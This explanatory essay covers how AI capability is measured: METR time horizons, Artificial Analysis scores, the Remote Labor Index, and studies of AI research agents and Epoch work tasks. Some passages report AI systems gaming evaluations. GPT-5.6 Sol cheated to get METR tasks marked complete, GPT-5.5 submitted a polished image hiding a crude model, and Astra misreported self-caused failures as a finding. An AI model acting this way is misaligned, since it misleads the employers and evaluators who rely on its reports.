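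A checker also can't distinguish an important theorem from a dull one. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own area and thought only seven were relevant. Some mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised. True statements are nearly as easy to generate as triples of ingredients, and most of them aren't worth proving. Erdős and Bloom had already judged the 68 problems on Epoch's list to be worth solving.

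Many fields lie between mathematics and fiction, with tests that are informative but slow or incomplete. Si and colleagues studied one such field, AI research, in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). They built a system that automatically carried out a model's ideas for training other models and measured the results. By keeping the best ideas and varying them, the system cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But when they trained the model that proposed the ideas on the same measurements, its average idea improved and its best ideas did not, as it settled on simple, safe changes.

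Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A couple can't hold the wedding 100 times and pick the best one, and they may disagree about which was best. The mathematical results are strong evidence that models can find valuable new ideas where they, or the people using them, can recognise success. The results are weaker evidence about fields where recognising a good idea takes a hundred hours of work, or where even experts can't agree afterwards on whether an idea was good.

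## How single scores relate to real work

The length of the jobs a system can finish, and how often it finishes them, may be a better guide to its usefulness than the number of puzzles it can solve, because an employer usually wants a job done properly the first time. Failed attempts matter less when a proof checker can reject a hundred of them with very little computation. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, combines job length and success rate in a single number called the *time horizon*.

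### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Skilled people do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their times, leaving out failed attempts.
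2. The model tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has the same shape as the one in item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $H$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of five hours refers to tasks that take a person five hours, not to how long the model works unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

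The horizon is much shorter if we require more reliability. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures determine the whole curve relating success to task length. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and extrapolating the curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Still, the extrapolation shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours guarantees little about work that has to be right almost every time.

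The gap between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes is also a clue to how uneven the model is. Suppose it failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, as a car might get punctures at a constant rate per mile. Its 80% horizon would then be

$$289 \text{ minutes} \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 93 \text{ minutes}$$

The real figure is less than a third of that. The most likely explanation is that some short tasks are very hard for the model and some long ones are easy, so length is only part of what makes a task difficult.

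METR estimates that GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts at a task would produce at least one success 94% of the time. For GPT-5 the figure is about 65%, assuming it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, because retrying doesn't help on tasks it always fails.

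### Cheating, context and other kinds of task

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating, which means getting a task marked as complete without doing it in a permitted way. R&D World reports three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
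| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, so the confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400. The lowest estimate is probably the most relevant to an employer, because an agent that merely fools the test hasn't produced a working program. It could still underestimate Sol's ability, because Sol might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if cheating had been impossible.

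METR is also running out of sufficiently long tasks. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in those areas also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a ten-hour horizon for programming might have a six-minute horizon for another kind of task.

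METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. The task times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might need far less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

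### Equal scores and different jobs

An index that averages many tests covers more kinds of work, but two models with the same score can suit quite different employers. In September 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week, and TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the scores of two leading models on each version:

| Version of the index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
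|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Fable's lead disappeared because the firm changed the tests. Version 4.3 added tests of command-line work and office automation, which suit Astra, while Fable was stronger at knowledge work and scientific computing. Their scores were equal, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63.

Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* shows Astra ahead of Fable by 41.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, but behind by 57.2% to 65.0% on a very hard general exam. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% on AutomationBench by November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Astra still beat Gemini on a programming test, by 65.5% to 61.2%.

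### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on real commissions instead of tasks written for a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

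Scores on the index have risen quickly from a very low start. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in late 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, or about 38 projects.

The Center also looked for a time horizon in these results and couldn't find one. Agents' success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. METR's method assumes that longer tasks are harder, which is roughly true of software but evidently not of freelance work in general.

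Work that only looked plausible also made judging harder. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, as anyone who opened it would notice. The Center built an AI judge to save money, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it might be good enough for choosing between them, but not for deciding whether to lay off a designer.

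But a low automation rate doesn't show that Fable 5 is less able than a person. Each project had its own specialist, and few jewellery designers can also animate an advertisement and analyse a data set. A single freelancer who attempted all 240 projects might well complete fewer than 38 to a professional standard. On the constitutive view, Fable's range across these fields is an argument for its general intelligence, even though most clients would reject its work.

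### Two research questions

The freelance projects came with a brief describing what the client wanted. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work in which deciding what to produce is a large part of the job. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it can handle. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the questions, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results.

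Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired machines that kept crashing and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues whom Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small experiments, mostly on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data. When these failed, it concluded that no method of that kind could work, which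 Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

The agents also had a program that reviewed their drafts and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and their papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

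Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software. Sol found better data but otherwise failed in similar ways. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. So the failures are probably not specific to one model or set of tools.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have released the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. Bias is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the agents' own reviewing program also gave the papers unfavorable reviews.

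### One weak step in a long job

Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent and all of them matter, the chance of finishing the job correctly is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

An uneven profile makes this worse. Suppose another agent has a 99% chance at nine of the steps and a 30% chance at the tenth. Its average is about 92%, but it finishes the job only 27% of the time, while an agent with that average at every step would finish about 44% of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise the uneven agent's completion rate only to 30%, while raising the weak step to 99% would raise it to 90%. Compensability is very low in a job like this, because excellent data analysis is of little use if the agent chose the wrong data.

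Epoch AI found something similar when it gave models some of its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, a conclusion the other runs didn't support.

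In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The 60% in the simple example depends on mistakes being independent and uncorrected, and both assumptions are often false. Mistakes may cluster, as when an agent misunderstands the whole project and gets every step wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets either all ten steps right or all ten wrong, it would finish the job 95% of the time. Agents can also correct their mistakes. If a check caught every failed step and the agent could retry it once with the same chance of success, the figure would rise from 60% to about 98%. If the check caught only half of the failures, the figure would be about 77%.

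Good checks may explain how some very long jobs succeed. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. That must have taken far more than ten steps, but a program's failure to start is a fairly clear sign of a mistake. The research agents also got feedback, from their reviewing program, but didn't use it well. So catching a mistake isn't enough if the agent can't think of a better approach.

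Employers also need to know whether an agent will succeed consistently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of business-data questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on how often it answered the other questions correctly. If it usually got those right, a second attempt would often expose an error, but if it always got them wrong, more attempts would only produce more wrong answers.

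### Higher scores, missing context and what field tests measure

General scores still have some use. Newer models have done better both on benchmarks and at freelance work, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such work benchmarks to go with real usefulness. Epoch has removed a basic charting task from its own tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

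Progress may also be smoother than the uneven profiles suggest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled more than 6,000 work tasks. They found that most progress was broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas. This is good support for using a general score to predict that the next generation of models will be more useful. It is weaker support for predicting success at a whole job, because the tasks were all text-based ones that a language model could at least attempt, and because models that improve at everything can still be held back by the same weak step.

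In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Fable 5.1 scores 68.6% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. Brand and Burnham point out that these tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that a model could do all of a lawyer's job.

A more serious defence of the models is that many failures at work have nothing to do with intelligence. Even a clever new employee will produce the wrong report if nobody tells her what the client disliked about the last one. She can't send an invoice without access to the accounts, or settle a dispute without permission to phone the customer. If a model had the same background, tools and authority as an experienced colleague, some of its failures would surely disappear.

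This defence works better for some failures than for others. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model still designed a cluttered graphic. Astra had enough information to see that its own settings had caused the missing answers. The research agents had money, tools, time and critical reviews that they didn't use well. But the original authors had spent months on their questions, and a software fault wiped part of one agent's working context 14 times and the other's five times. The agents also forgot some of their instructions as the work went on.

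Field tests measure a combination of the model, its software, its budget, the brief and the judge, so we usually can't tell from them which of these caused a success or failure. For the latest Remote Labor Index results, for example, the Center for AI Safety gave agents better tools for operating a computer, added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, and allowed Fable 5 $150 per project instead of the usual $50. These changes make the test more like real use, but some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may have come from them rather than from the models.

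To separate the causes, researchers could run old and new models with identical tools and budgets, then give each model more background and see which failures remain. They would also need to test people under the same conditions. Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask any outside researchers to spend six days on the two questions. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so a competent human newcomer might have failed as well.
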